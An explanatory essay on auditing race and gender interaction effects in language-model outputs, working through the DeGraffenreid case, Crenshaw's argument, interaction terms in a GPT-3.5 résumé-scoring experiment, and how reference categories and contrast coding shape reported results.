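# Race and gender combined in language-model outputs: interaction effects and the choice of reference category

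## Race, gender and the claim that the two combine

People use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort job applications, draft reference letters and get advice about money or health. Researchers test whether the answers change with the race or gender of the person in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Many of these tests now combine race and gender, because a model may favour women over men among White candidates but show a quite different pattern among Black candidates. A group defined by both race and gender, such as Black women or White men, is called an *intersectional group*.

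Published tests disagree about which of these groups models treat worst. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about named people and found the least favourable answers for names associated with Black women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had a model score résumés and found that it disadvantaged Black men. Chupilkin (2026) states his finding in his title, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*. Studies of the same model can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, an audit of ChatGPT, cites one team that found extensive racial and gender bias in a version of ChatGPT that screened résumés, and another that found neither in the same version.

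Differences in models and tasks explain some of this. But "intersectional" also covers several separate claims, and readers can mistake a study's support for one of them as support for another. The word comes from American employment law, where the problem was also choosing whom to compare with whom.

### The General Motors case

Until May 1970 the General Motors plant in St. Louis kept women off its assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had one Black woman on its staff before 1970, a janitor, and hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. That brought the total to 155 in a workforce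 of about 8,500, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. When a recession followed, the company laid off workers in January 1974 under a "last hired, first fired" rule that covered everyone who had joined after May 1968, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

Five Black women sued General Motors under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on discrimination in employment, claiming discrimination against them as Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), the district court ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women before the Act took effect, although those women were White. The court considered the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race case against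 the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge in the other case refused the merger, the court dismissed the whole action. The appeals court later upheld part of the result on different grounds, reversed part of it, and said it did not entirely share the lower court's reasoning.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw built her argument on this case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She pointed out that when all women are compared with all men, the hiring of White women can hide a failure to hire Black women. Comparing all Black workers with all White workers has the same defect, since it pools Black women with Black men. An employer could therefore pass both comparisons and still have excluded Black women.

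She compared it with *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, in which the court made the opposite mistake. It would not let a Black woman represent women at the company because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman. Over the years in dispute, White men held 70 to 77% of first-level supervisory jobs, Black men 9 to 11%, White women 2 to 3% and Black women 0 to 2%. The plaintiff could not use the figures for all women or for all Black workers, and the figures for Black women alone covered too few people to prove much.

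A footnote by Crenshaw is relevant to the audits that find White men at the bottom. White men who sue for "reverse discrimination" are also making a compound claim. Under the *DeGraffenreid* rule, they could not prove race discrimination, because the employer treats White women well, or sex discrimination, because it treats Black men well. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a White man's claim on that ground. She attributed this to courts treating White men as the norm and so not noticing that "White man" also combines race and gender.

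### Three claims under one word

When people call a result intersectional, they may mean that a group, such as Black women, has an outcome that figures for "women" or "Black people" do not describe. They may mean that the group fares worst. Or they may mean that the effects of race and gender do not add, so that someone who knew how a model treats women in general and Black people in general would still mispredict how it treats Black women.

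The *group mean* is the average model output for one intersectional group. A *simple effect* is the effect of one attribute within one level of the other, such as the gender gap among Black candidates. The *average effect* of gender, which many papers call a main effect, is the gender gap averaged over Black and White candidates. The *interaction* is the difference between two simple effects, such as the gender gap among Black candidates minus the gender gap among White candidates.

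The table gives invented scores out of 100 for four imaginary models. The gender gap is the women's mean minus the men's.

| | Marks down women and Black candidates | Marks up women, marks down Black candidates | Marks up women and Black candidates | Marks down Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 76 | 70 | 80 |
| White women | 76 | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| Black men | 74 | 70 | 76 | 80 |
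| Black women | 70 | 74 | 80 | 68 |
| Gender gap, White candidates | −4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Gender gap, Black candidates | −4 | +4 | +4 | −12 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

Where the interaction in this table is zero, the four groups still have four different means, and one group is clearly last. So a group can have its own outcome, and can fare worst, when the effects of race and gender only add. Which group comes last then depends only on the direction of the two average effects, so Black women, Black men and White men can each come last in some audit without any interaction between race and gender.

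Salinas and colleagues report worse advice for names associated with women and for names associated with racial minorities, and the worst advice for names associated with both. In Chupilkin's data, the average effects favour women, Black applicants and degree holders, and applicants in none of these groups receive the lowest ratings. Adding the separate effects would produce either ranking, so the ranking alone is not evidence of an interaction, although there may also be one.

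The model that marks down only Black women is the case Crenshaw worried about. White women and Black men lose nothing, yet the average effects of being a woman and of being Black are each −6. A reader who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the model also penalises White women and Black men. Something like this happens with real data. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* gives an example where summing the separate effects misleads, an experiment by Schulman and colleagues on referrals for a heart procedure, in which fictitious patients differed in age, gender and race.

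Averages by race and by gender can also hide an interaction. Suppose White men and Black women average 78, while White women and Black men average 74. Women and men then have the same overall mean, as do Black and White candidates, but women score 4 points lower than men among White candidates and 4 points higher among Black candidates. The interaction is 8 points, and no single group scores lowest.

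Testing whether race and gender interact requires all four group means. In *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, the political scientists Block, Golder and Golder stress that neither a difference between Black and White women nor the lack of one settles the question, because the answer also depends on the difference between Black and White men. An audit that compares only Black women and White men varies race and gender at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

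### How a paired audit works

Most of the evidence comes from *paired audits*, experiments that change only the identity in a prompt and compare the outputs. The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Chupilkin, for example, asked language models to rate an application for a $10,000 loan. Every applicant had held the same job for three years, earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680. Only the sentence giving the applicant's age, race, gender, citizenship and education varied.

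The output in that experiment is a score, which is the easiest kind to analyse because group means can be calculated from it directly. In other audits, the model makes a choice. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. Salinas and colleagues asked for advice on matters such as how to negotiate over a car.

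Free text is harder to analyze because researchers must decide what to count before they can calculate a group mean. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences of the form "The [group] woman works as a…" and counted the jobs in 396,000 completions. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, wrote thirty pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, then ran the letters through software that sorts words into categories. Because Mao and colleagues varied only gender, their design can measure a gender gap but cannot show whether that gap depends on race.

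Among real applicants, race and gender are correlated with schooling, work history and address, so a gap in a model's scores might reflect any of these. Audits break that link by assigning names to résumés at random, as An, Huang and colleagues did, or by running every combination of attributes, as Chupilkin did. Identity then has no systematic connection with anything else in the prompt. Models also give somewhat different answers to the same question on different runs, so Chupilkin ran each profile ten times on each model. A gap too large to be explained by this variation must come from the words that changed.

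Audits also avoid the small-sample problem that defeated the plaintiff in the Hughes Helicopter case, because a researcher who needs more Black women in the sample can write more prompts.

The causal claim holds only within the experiment. The researcher randomises a cue, such as a name or a phrase, and different cues for the same group need not have the same effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, in which the choice of cue changed both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. A gap in test scores also does not establish that anyone has been denied a loan. As Chupilkin notes, that depends on how people use the model in actual decisions.

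### Whether a regression can test the theory

An audit usually estimates the interaction with a regression, a statistical fit that assigns a number, called a coefficient, to each attribute and, if the researcher includes it, another to their combination. Many scholars of intersectionality object that they study racism and sexism as systems of power that shape people's lives together, which a coefficient from one dataset captures poorly. *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a systematic review, reports the concern that the idea loses its focus on power and its roots in Black feminist theory as it spreads between disciplines. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* lists more practical complaints, including that the available categories reflect dominant narratives and that averages treat everyone in a group as alike.

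The objection matters most when the interaction turns out to be zero. *Understanding unequal ageing*, following the health researchers Bauer and Scheim, calls it a mistake to conclude from this that intersectionality has failed, since it is more a framework for understanding social power than a hypothesis that data could refute. Its example is health, where the gaps between intersectional groups are typically large and mostly additive, which means that people with two disadvantages are still affected by both.

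Block, Golder and Golder answer that the theory does make at least one testable claim, that categories such as race and gender are not separable. If an outcome depends on race alone, on gender alone, or on each separately, the claim is false for that outcome. In their words, "no interaction effect, no intersectionality". In *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) also argue, more carefully, that some characteristic claims of the literature are about the causal effects of belonging to intersecting categories, and that researchers can test those claims.

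Both camps can find support in Crenshaw's text. She wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line to justify defining intersectional bias in language models as a departure from the sum, though it calls this a working definition and not the theory's own. But nine pages later Crenshaw listed several ways in which Black women experience discrimination. Sometimes it resembles what White women face, and sometimes what Black men face. Often it is the combined effect of both. Sometimes it is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination" but directed at Black women as such, and only this last form clearly requires an interaction.

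The slogan is too strong as a reading of Crenshaw, but it is right about the claim that effects do not add. If a model's résumé scores show no interaction between race and gender, that is evidence against the claim for that model and that task. The model may still rank Black women last, and the result is not evidence about how racism and sexism work in society.

Block, Golder and Golder count fifteen ways in which two attributes with two levels each can combine to influence an outcome, and finding an interaction does not by itself show which one applies. If three groups score 80 and the fourth scores 68, the interaction is −12 whether the fourth group is Black women or White men.

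## The interaction term, worked through on one résumé-scoring experiment

An, Huang, Lin and Tai released *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* as a preprint in 2024 and published an extended version in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025. They report how White women, Black men and Black women scored relative to White men, as well as averages by gender and by race. They do not report the interaction, but readers can calculate it from the other figures in two lines of arithmetic.

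### Building and scoring the résumés

The team collected entry-level job advertisements from Indeed and Snagajob and chose 20 positions, some with many women or Black workers and some with few. For each position they downloaded 1,250 real résumés and extracted the work histories, schooling, skills and home states. They then combined these details at random into about 361,000 fictitious résumés, so an invented applicant could have one person's work history and another's schooling. They gave each résumé a random name typical of Black women, White women, Black men or White men, in equal numbers of about 90,000 per group.

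The experiment used GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's cheap and popular model. The prompt contained a résumé and a short instruction naming the job, and the model had to return a score from 0 to 100. The team kept the instruction short to imitate an untrained recruiter who knows little about the position.

They ran three regressions on these scores. All three adjusted for the contents of the résumé, the position, the state and the applicant's last job title, although random assignment means that these adjustments should hardly affect the gaps between groups. The regressions differed in how they coded identity. One used a single indicator for anyone female or Black, another used separate indicators for female and for Black, and the third used an indicator for each group except White men. White men are the *reference category* in the third regression, meaning the group it measures the others against.

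| Coding of identity | Comparison | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | Everyone female or Black, against White men | +0.099 | below 0.05 |
| Two indicators | Women against men | +0.452 | below 0.001 |
| Two indicators | Black against White candidates | −0.074 | below 0.1 |
| Three indicators | White women against White men | +0.223 | below 0.001 |
| Three indicators | Black men against White men | −0.303 | below 0.001 |
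| Three indicators | Black women against White men | +0.379 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. Someone who saw only the first row would think GPT-3.5 slightly favours minorities. From the next two rows, the model seems to favour women and barely react to race. Only the last three rows show that Black men lose about as much as White women gain.

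### From four means to four coefficients

The usual equation for an interaction is

score = a + b(woman) + c(Black) + d(woman × Black)

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "Black" is 1 for a Black candidate and 0 for a White one. Their product is 1 only for Black women. Putting in the ones and zeros gives each group's mean.

| Group | woman | Black | woman × Black | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
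| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| White women | 1 | 0 | 0 | a + b |
| Black men | 0 | 1 | 0 | a + c |
| Black women | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + b + c + d |

There are four means and four coefficients, so the equation fits the means exactly and each coefficient can be solved for. The first, a, is the mean for White men. Subtracting it from the White women's mean leaves b, which is the gender gap among White candidates. Subtracting it from the Black men's mean leaves c, the race gap among men. What remains of the Black women's mean after taking away a, b and c is d:

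d = Black women − White women − Black men + White men

The term d is the interaction because it equals (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men), the difference between the two gender gaps. Regrouping the same terms gives (Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men), the race gap among women minus the race gap among men. The two expressions are equal, so asking whether the gender gap depends on race is the same as asking whether the race gap depends on gender.

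For GPT-3.5, b is 0.223 and c is −0.303. If the two effects simply added, Black women would score 0.080 below White men (0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080), which is the *additive prediction*. They actually scored 0.379 above White men, so d is 0.379 + 0.080 = 0.459.

The gender gap is therefore 0.223 points among White candidates and 0.379 + 0.303 = 0.682 among Black candidates, about three times as large. The race gap changes direction, since a Black name lowers a man's score by 0.303 points and raises a woman's by 0.379 − 0.223 = 0.156. None of the three regressions directly tests the 0.156 or the difference between the two gender gaps, 0.682 − 0.223 = 0.459, though with some 90,000 résumés in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the 0.459. The arithmetic also does not show that the 0.459 is a bonus specific to Black women, because refitting with another reference category would attach it to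 a different group.

The coefficient b is often misread as "the effect of being a woman". Once the product is in the equation, b measures the gender difference among White candidates only. In the regression with two indicators and no product, the coefficient for women was 0.452. Adding the product would lower it to 0.223 because of this change in meaning, even though the scores would be the same.

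The other misreading is to treat the coefficient for Black women, 0.379, as the interaction. The regression with three group indicators has no product term, but Block, Golder and Golder show in *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality* that it is the same model in another form. Its coefficient for Black women is b + c + d, so a reader must subtract the other two coefficients, b and c, to get d. Health researchers have separate names for these quantities. *Willingness to Use Digital Health Screening and Tracking Tools for Public Health*, which compares sexual minority women with heterosexual men, uses "joint disparity" for the whole sum, "referent disparities" for the two single-attribute gaps, and "excess intersectional disparity" for the remainder, d.

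### What the averages leave out

The regression with two indicators has no term for the interaction, so it has to summarise two different gender gaps in one number. When the four groups are equally large, as they are here, that number is the plain average:

- Gender: (0.223 + 0.682) / 2 = 0.4525, which the paper reports as 0.452.
- Race: (−0.303 + 0.156) / 2 = −0.0735, which the paper reports as −0.074.

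The average effect of gender is b + d/2, and the average effect of race is c + d/2.

The gender average has the right direction for both Black and White candidates, but it is twice the true gap among White candidates and a third smaller than the true gap among Black candidates. The race average is close to zero because a loss for men and a gain for women nearly cancel, so it describes neither group. Its p-value is also above the usual 0.05 threshold, so a study that looked only at the averages would probably have reported no effect of race.

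The average race effect also depends on the mix of men and women in the sample. The team made men and women equally common, but real applicants for a given job may be mostly one or the other. If GPT-3.5's gaps were the same for every job, the average race effect would be −0.257 in a pool of 90% men, zero in a pool of about two-thirds women, and +0.110 in a pool of 90% women. Two employers with different applicant pools could therefore use the same model and prompt and find race effects in opposite directions.

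Pooling everyone who is female or Black causes a similar problem. The pool has three groups of equal size, two of them made up of women, and its average is (0.379 + 0.223 − 0.303) / 3, or just under 0.1, which the paper reports as +0.099. If GPT-3.5 had penalised Black men about twice as heavily, by 0.602 points, the pooled figure would have been zero and the model would have looked neutral. An, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking down the pooled figure after reporting it, and they say that the gain comes entirely from women.

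### Comparing Black women with White men

Testing only Black women and White men cannot reveal an interaction between race and gender, however many résumés the researcher adds. A researcher with a small budget might choose these two groups in the belief that an interaction would show most clearly between them.

In the table of group means, the mean for Black women minus the mean for White men is b + c + d. The average effect of gender is b + d/2, and the average effect of race is c + d/2. These also add up to b + c + d, so the gap between Black women and White men equals the sum of the two average effects, whatever the interaction is. In the paper's figures, the sum is 0.452 − 0.074 = 0.378, which matches the reported gap of 0.379 apart from rounding.

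The gap gives no information about d, even though d is part of the formula, because b and c can change to offset it. The table below compares GPT-3.5 with two hypothetical models that have the same average effects.

| | Imaginary model, negative interaction | Imaginary model, no interaction | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White women | +0.682 | +0.453 | +0.223 |
| Black men | +0.156 | −0.074 | −0.303 |
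| Black women | +0.379 | +0.379 | +0.379 |
| Average gender effect | +0.453 | +0.453 | +0.453 |
| Average race effect | −0.074 | −0.074 | −0.074 |
| Interaction | −0.459 | 0 | +0.459 |

Black women score 0.379 points above White men in every column. Black men, however, score 0.156 points above White men in the first column and 0.303 below them in the last. An audit comparing only Black women with White men would therefore show the same gap for all three models. Knowing the two average effects as well would not help, because they already determine that gap.

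Comparing the other pair of opposite groups has the same defect. White women minus Black men is b − c, which equals the average gender effect minus the average race effect. For GPT-3.5, this difference is 0.526.

### How well the result holds up

The team tested the pattern in several ways. Women scored higher in both halves when the jobs were split by the share of workers who are women, and Black men scored lower in both halves when the jobs were split by the share who are Black. The team also repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data. Black women's lead over White men averaged about 0.38 across these subsamples and was above 0.20 in more than 99% of them. The results also held when the team added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without the employer's equal-opportunity statement.

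The subsamples rule out a few unusual résumés as the cause of the gaps. They cannot show whether different names would have produced the same gaps, because every subsample draws from the same set of names.

The results did differ by state. Women's advantage was larger for applicants from California and New York, which voted Democratic in 2020, and the penalty for Black men was larger in Florida, Georgia and Texas. The prompts never mentioned politics. The team calls this pattern suggestive because it covers only five states, which differ in many ways besides their votes.

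For the journal version, they also ran the experiment on GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* says in its abstract that the models gave women higher scores and that "many" were biased against Black men. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's summary for the economics website VoxDev, says in one place that most models marked Black men down, but in another that the pattern held across all five.

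Even if all five models did give women higher scores and Black men the lowest, that would not show an interaction, since purely additive effects of race and gender can produce the same pattern. GPT-3.5 shows an interaction because Black women outscored White women while Black men scored below White men. Establishing an interaction in the other four models also requires the mean score for Black women.

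VoxDev also proposes that the models have absorbed stereotypes specific to Black men, and suggests that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcorrected in some places. Either explanation could be true. The experiment varied names and measured scores, so its results are consistent with both.

### How large the differences are

Black men lost an average of 0.303 points out of 100. Because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, most Black men probably got the score they would have got with a White name, and a few dropped a whole step. If every change were a single five-point drop, about 6 résumés in 100 would account for the average loss.

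A drop like that matters when it takes someone below a cutoff. The team tried cutoffs from 60 to 85 and highlighted 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached. Compared with White men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to reach 80 and White women 1.4 points more likely, while Black men were 1.4 points less likely. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, roughly 363 Black women, 360 White women, 346 White men and 332 Black men would reach it.

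The interaction also appears in pass rates at the cutoff. The gender gap is 1.4 points among White candidates and 3.1 among Black candidates, a difference of 1.7. But Black women's lead over White women shrinks to 0.3 points, so an interaction can have different proportions in pass rates than in scores. For an employer using this cutoff, the main racial difference is between Black men and White men.

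*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites two of the experiments on human employers that paired audits imitate. At 108 large American companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, close to GPT-3.5's 1.4-point gap between White and Black men. In an earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago, the gap was 3.2 points, which amounted to 50% more callbacks for White names because callbacks were so rare. GPT-3.5's gap, by comparison, lowered a Black man's chance of reaching the cutoff by about 4%.

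Even a small gap can affect many people when it applies across a large population. VoxDev estimates that the GPT-3.5 differences could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. These figures extrapolate from one model, one short prompt and one cutoff to a national labour market, so they are best read as an illustration.

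The ranking can reverse on a different task. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview, and the answer was yes for 91% of them. The model favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and White names by 2.12. If their race test had equal numbers of men and women, the rule about opposite groups puts Black women about 4 points below White men. Black women ranked first in the scoring experiment. The two studies also used different résumés, names and prompts, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible, but "GPT-3.5 favours women" is too broad a conclusion to draw from either.

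Developers have since replaced all five models that An, Huang and colleagues tested. In the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, the significant gaps favour women and Black names. Gao and colleagues included all four groups in their gender test but published only the average gaps by race and by gender. Readers can calculate from those averages how Black women compare with White men, but not whether race and gender interact in any of the newer models.

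## What a reference category changes and what it leaves alone

An, Huang and colleagues measured every group in their résumé experiment against White men. The regression would have fitted the scores equally well with any of the other three groups as the reference. The table shows the coefficients each choice would have produced in the equation with a gender term, a race term and their product.

| Reference category | Gender coefficient | Race coefficient | Product coefficient |
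|---|---|---|---|
| White men | woman +0.223 | Black −0.303 | woman × Black +0.459 |
| White women | man −0.223 | Black +0.156 | man × Black −0.459 |
| Black men | woman +0.682 | White +0.303 | woman × White −0.459 |
| Black women | man −0.682 | White −0.156 | man × White +0.459 |

Every row reproduces the same four group means. In the last row, White men's distance from Black women is the sum of all three coefficients, −0.682 − 0.156 + 0.459 = −0.379, which is the reported gap. The other gaps between groups and the size of the interaction also stay the same across rows. The interaction's sign flips when the reference category changes on either race or gender, but not when it changes on both.

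The choice of reference category does change how the result is described. GPT-3.5 seems to give women a bonus and Black men a penalty when White men are the reference, which is how VoxDev presents the result, labelling White men "baseline". Every other group appears to get a bonus when Black men are the reference, and a penalty when Black women are. The data cannot show which description is right, because every résumé had a name, so there was no neutral applicant from whom to measure a bonus or a penalty.

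The race coefficient can be misread in the same way as the gender coefficient. The first row gives the race gap among men, and the second gives the race gap among women. Both are labelled "Black" because regression software prints the indicator's name but not the group the coefficient applies to. A reader who took "Black" to mean the race effect for all candidates would conclude from the first row that the model penalises Black candidates and from the second that it favours them.

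The p-values change as well, because each one is for the gap between one group and the reference. With White men as the reference, a reader gets p-values for three of the six gaps between pairs of groups. The missing three include the largest gap in the experiment, the 0.682 points between Black women and Black men.

With White women as the reference, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* would probably have reported a significant *positive* coefficient for "Black". The main text doesn't give the p-value for this comparison, but it can be estimated. The paper plots confidence intervals without printing standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically move if the researchers repeated the experiment. However, the average race effect, −0.074, has a reported p-value between 0.05 and 0.1, which implies a standard error between 0.038 and 0.045. With four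 equal groups, the gap between any two of them has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.053 to 0.064. Black women's lead of 0.156 over White women is then 2.4 to 2.9 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of around 0.01. This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores vary equally in all four groups and that the paper's adjustment for job positions affects all the gaps alike.

Codes other than 0 and 1 change the coefficients again. If a researcher codes women as +½ and men as −½, and does the same for Black and White candidates, no group is coded 0. The gender and race coefficients become the average effects, about 0.452 and −0.074, while the product coefficient stays at 0.459. With codes of +1 and −1, the first two coefficients halve and the product coefficient falls to a quarter, 0.115. Two papers with the same results can therefore report interaction coefficients that differ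 by a factor of four.

### Four races instead of two

With two races and two genders there is only one interaction, so the choice of reference category does not affect whether it is significant. With more races there are several interactions, each comparing the gender gap in one race with the gap in the reference race.

Suppose an audit finds that women outscore men by 0.2 points among White candidates, 0.7 among Black candidates, 0.4 among Hispanic candidates and 0.5 among Asian candidates. Each gap has a standard error of 0.15, and each comes from a separate set of prompts. The difference between two of these gaps has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.212. Dividing the difference by 0.212 gives z, and by convention a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. The table shows each difference with its z in brackets.

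| Reference race | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | +0.5 (2.36) | +0.2 (0.94) | +0.3 (1.41) |
| Black | −0.5 (−2.36) | – | −0.3 (−1.41) | −0.2 (−0.94) |
| Hispanic | −0.2 (−0.94) | +0.3 (1.41) | – | +0.1 (0.47) |
| Asian | −0.3 (−1.41) | +0.2 (0.94) | −0.1 (−0.47) | – |

From the same data, a paper that used White candidates as the reference would report a significant interaction for Black candidates (p = 0.018), while a paper that used Hispanic candidates would report no significant interaction.

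The three coefficients in a row also share the noise in the reference group. If the gender gap among White candidates came out too low by chance, all three numbers in the first row would be too high, and three positive interactions would look like stronger evidence than they are.

A *joint test* checks whether the true gender gap could be the same for all four races. The average gap is 0.45, and the four gaps differ from it by −0.25, +0.25, −0.05 and +0.05. The sum of the squared differences, divided by 0.15², is 5.78. If the true gaps were equal, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a value of 5.78 or more would occur about 12% of the time. The calculation doesn't use a reference race, so the result is the same whichever race the regression leaves out.

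The 12% shows only that estimates this noisy often spread out this much, not that the gaps are equal. It is consistent with the single significant result because the White–Black comparison is the largest of six possible ones. A common correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.018 × 6 ≈ 0.11.

The joint test can also detect a difference that the printed coefficients don't show. Suppose the gaps were 0.45 for White candidates, 0.8 for Black candidates, 0.1 for Hispanic candidates and 0.45 for Asian candidates. No interaction measured against White candidates would pass the threshold, since the largest has a z of 1.65. Yet the joint test gives a statistic of 10.9, with a p-value of about 0.012. The largest difference is between Black and Hispanic candidates, and the table doesn't include that comparison when White candidates, whose gap is in the middle,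 are the reference category.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares pairs of racial groups within each sex instead of comparing every group with White patients. With a basic prompt, it reports six significant racial differences in accuracy among female patients for models that read images. GPT-5 was less accurate for Black patients than for White or Hispanic patients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate for Asian patients than for White or Hispanic patients, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate for Hispanic patients than for White or Black patients. A table with White patients as the reference would have shown only three of these six differences. The p-values range from 0.02 to just under 0.05, so the evidence for any single difference is weak.

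In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of dental X-ray assessments, Claude's confidence was 0.30 to 0.39 points higher on a 100-point scale for each non-White group than for White patients. The non-White groups differ from one another by less than 0.1 points, so if any of them were the reference, only White patients would stand out. The same numbers can be described as Claude being more confident about minority patients or less confident about White patients, and the two descriptions suggest different places to look for a cause.

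### Who usually gets left out

In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, the sociologists Johfre and Freese (2021) counted which reference groups researchers use for race and gender. They looked at tables that used either variable to predict an outcome, covering five and a half years of *American Sociological Review* and two and a half years of *Demography*, both ending in June 2019. The reference group included White people in 92% of the 132 tables with a race variable, and it was men in 76% of the 230 tables with a gender variable.

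Only about half of the tables with a race variable named the reference category, and only about a fifth of those with a gender variable did. Where a table had only a row labelled "female", Johfre and Freese assumed that the reference was male, so part of their count is inference. They object that any other reader has to make the same guess. An, Huang and colleagues are clearer, naming White men as the omitted group in each regression that uses them as the reference.

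Johfre and Freese object to the convention for two reasons. The first, a cultural one, is that using the dominant group as the reference category repeats a habit of language in which that group seems to have no race or gender, as when people read "a man" as "a White man". They cite an experiment by Chestnut and Markman in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping because it made boys the standard. It is a reasonable guess that a regression table affects its readers in a similar way, but the experiment only provides evidence about sentences.

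Their second reason is practical, and the résumé experiment supports it. When a regression includes an interaction and White men are the reference, the intercept can give White men's expected outcome directly. A reader who wants the figure for Black women has to add up several coefficients, and cannot calculate its standard error from an ordinary table. Research on disadvantage therefore often reports results for the most disadvantaged groups in the form that is hardest to read.

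They propose five guidelines, to be tried in order until one applies:

1. If theory makes one category the natural starting point, such as the control group in an experiment, use that one.
2. If the other categories all branch off from one, use that one. Divorced, widowed and never married are all defined by their relation to "married".
3. If the categories stand for amounts, such as age bands, use the lowest.
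4. If one category is simply the absence of another, such as "not married", use the absence.
5. Otherwise, choose the reference that makes the printed coefficients positive, because people read positive numbers more easily.

Race and gender normally fall under the fifth guideline. Following it in the résumé experiment would make Black men the reference, with White men at +0.303, White women at +0.526 and Black women at +0.682. This works when each group has its own indicator but fails with a product term, because each of the four rows in the first table above contains at least one negative coefficient.

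The fifth guideline also creates a statistical problem. A researcher who follows it chooses the reference after seeing the results, and choosing the lowest group guarantees that the table will include the largest gap. In the invented example with four races, the researcher would choose White candidates, the reference with the significant interaction. A researcher who follows this guideline should also report the joint test.

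### Measuring each group against the average

Johfre and Freese also describe contrasts that need no reference group. A *mean contrast* is a group's difference from the overall mean, with each group weighted by its share of the sample. A *binary contrast* is the group's difference from the mean of everyone else, which equals the mean contrast divided by one minus the group's share. The table shows both for GPT-3.5's scores, with a quarter of the sample in each group.

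| Group | Against White men | Against Black men | Mean contrast | Binary contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | +0.303 | −0.075 | −0.100 |
| White women | +0.223 | +0.526 | +0.148 | +0.198 |
| Black men | −0.303 | 0 | −0.378 | −0.504 |
| Black women | +0.379 | +0.682 | +0.304 | +0.406 |

The last two columns include a number for every group, including White men, who score slightly below average. An, Huang and colleagues had in effect already calculated the White men's binary contrast. Their pooled comparison of everyone female or Black against White men gave +0.099, which is the same contrast with the sign reversed, apart from rounding.

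Johfre and Freese give an example from a large American survey that asked people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. With Latino respondents as the reference, Black respondents score 0.380 higher, and the difference is significant. Their mean contrast, which compares them with the average, is 0.005 and not significant. Both results are correct, since Black respondents rank themselves above Latino respondents and almost exactly at the average.

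White respondents in that survey have a mean contrast of 0.099 but a binary contrast of 0.280. The mean contrast is smaller because they make up nearly two-thirds of the sample, so the overall mean is close to their own. *Binary Contrasts for Unordered Polytomous Regressors* (2022), which introduces a command for calculating these figures in the statistics program Stata, identifies this as the main weakness of mean contrasts.

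The researcher sets the group sizes in an audit, so the weakness is easy to avoid, but a reader still needs to know the sizes. If White men had made up 70% of the résumés and each other group 10%, the mean contrast for White men would have shrunk from −0.075 to −0.030 with no change in GPT-3.5's scoring. Neither kind of contrast measures the interaction directly, but a reader can calculate it by putting the mean contrasts into the usual formula in place of the group means, which again gives 0.459.

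### Comparing race effects across models

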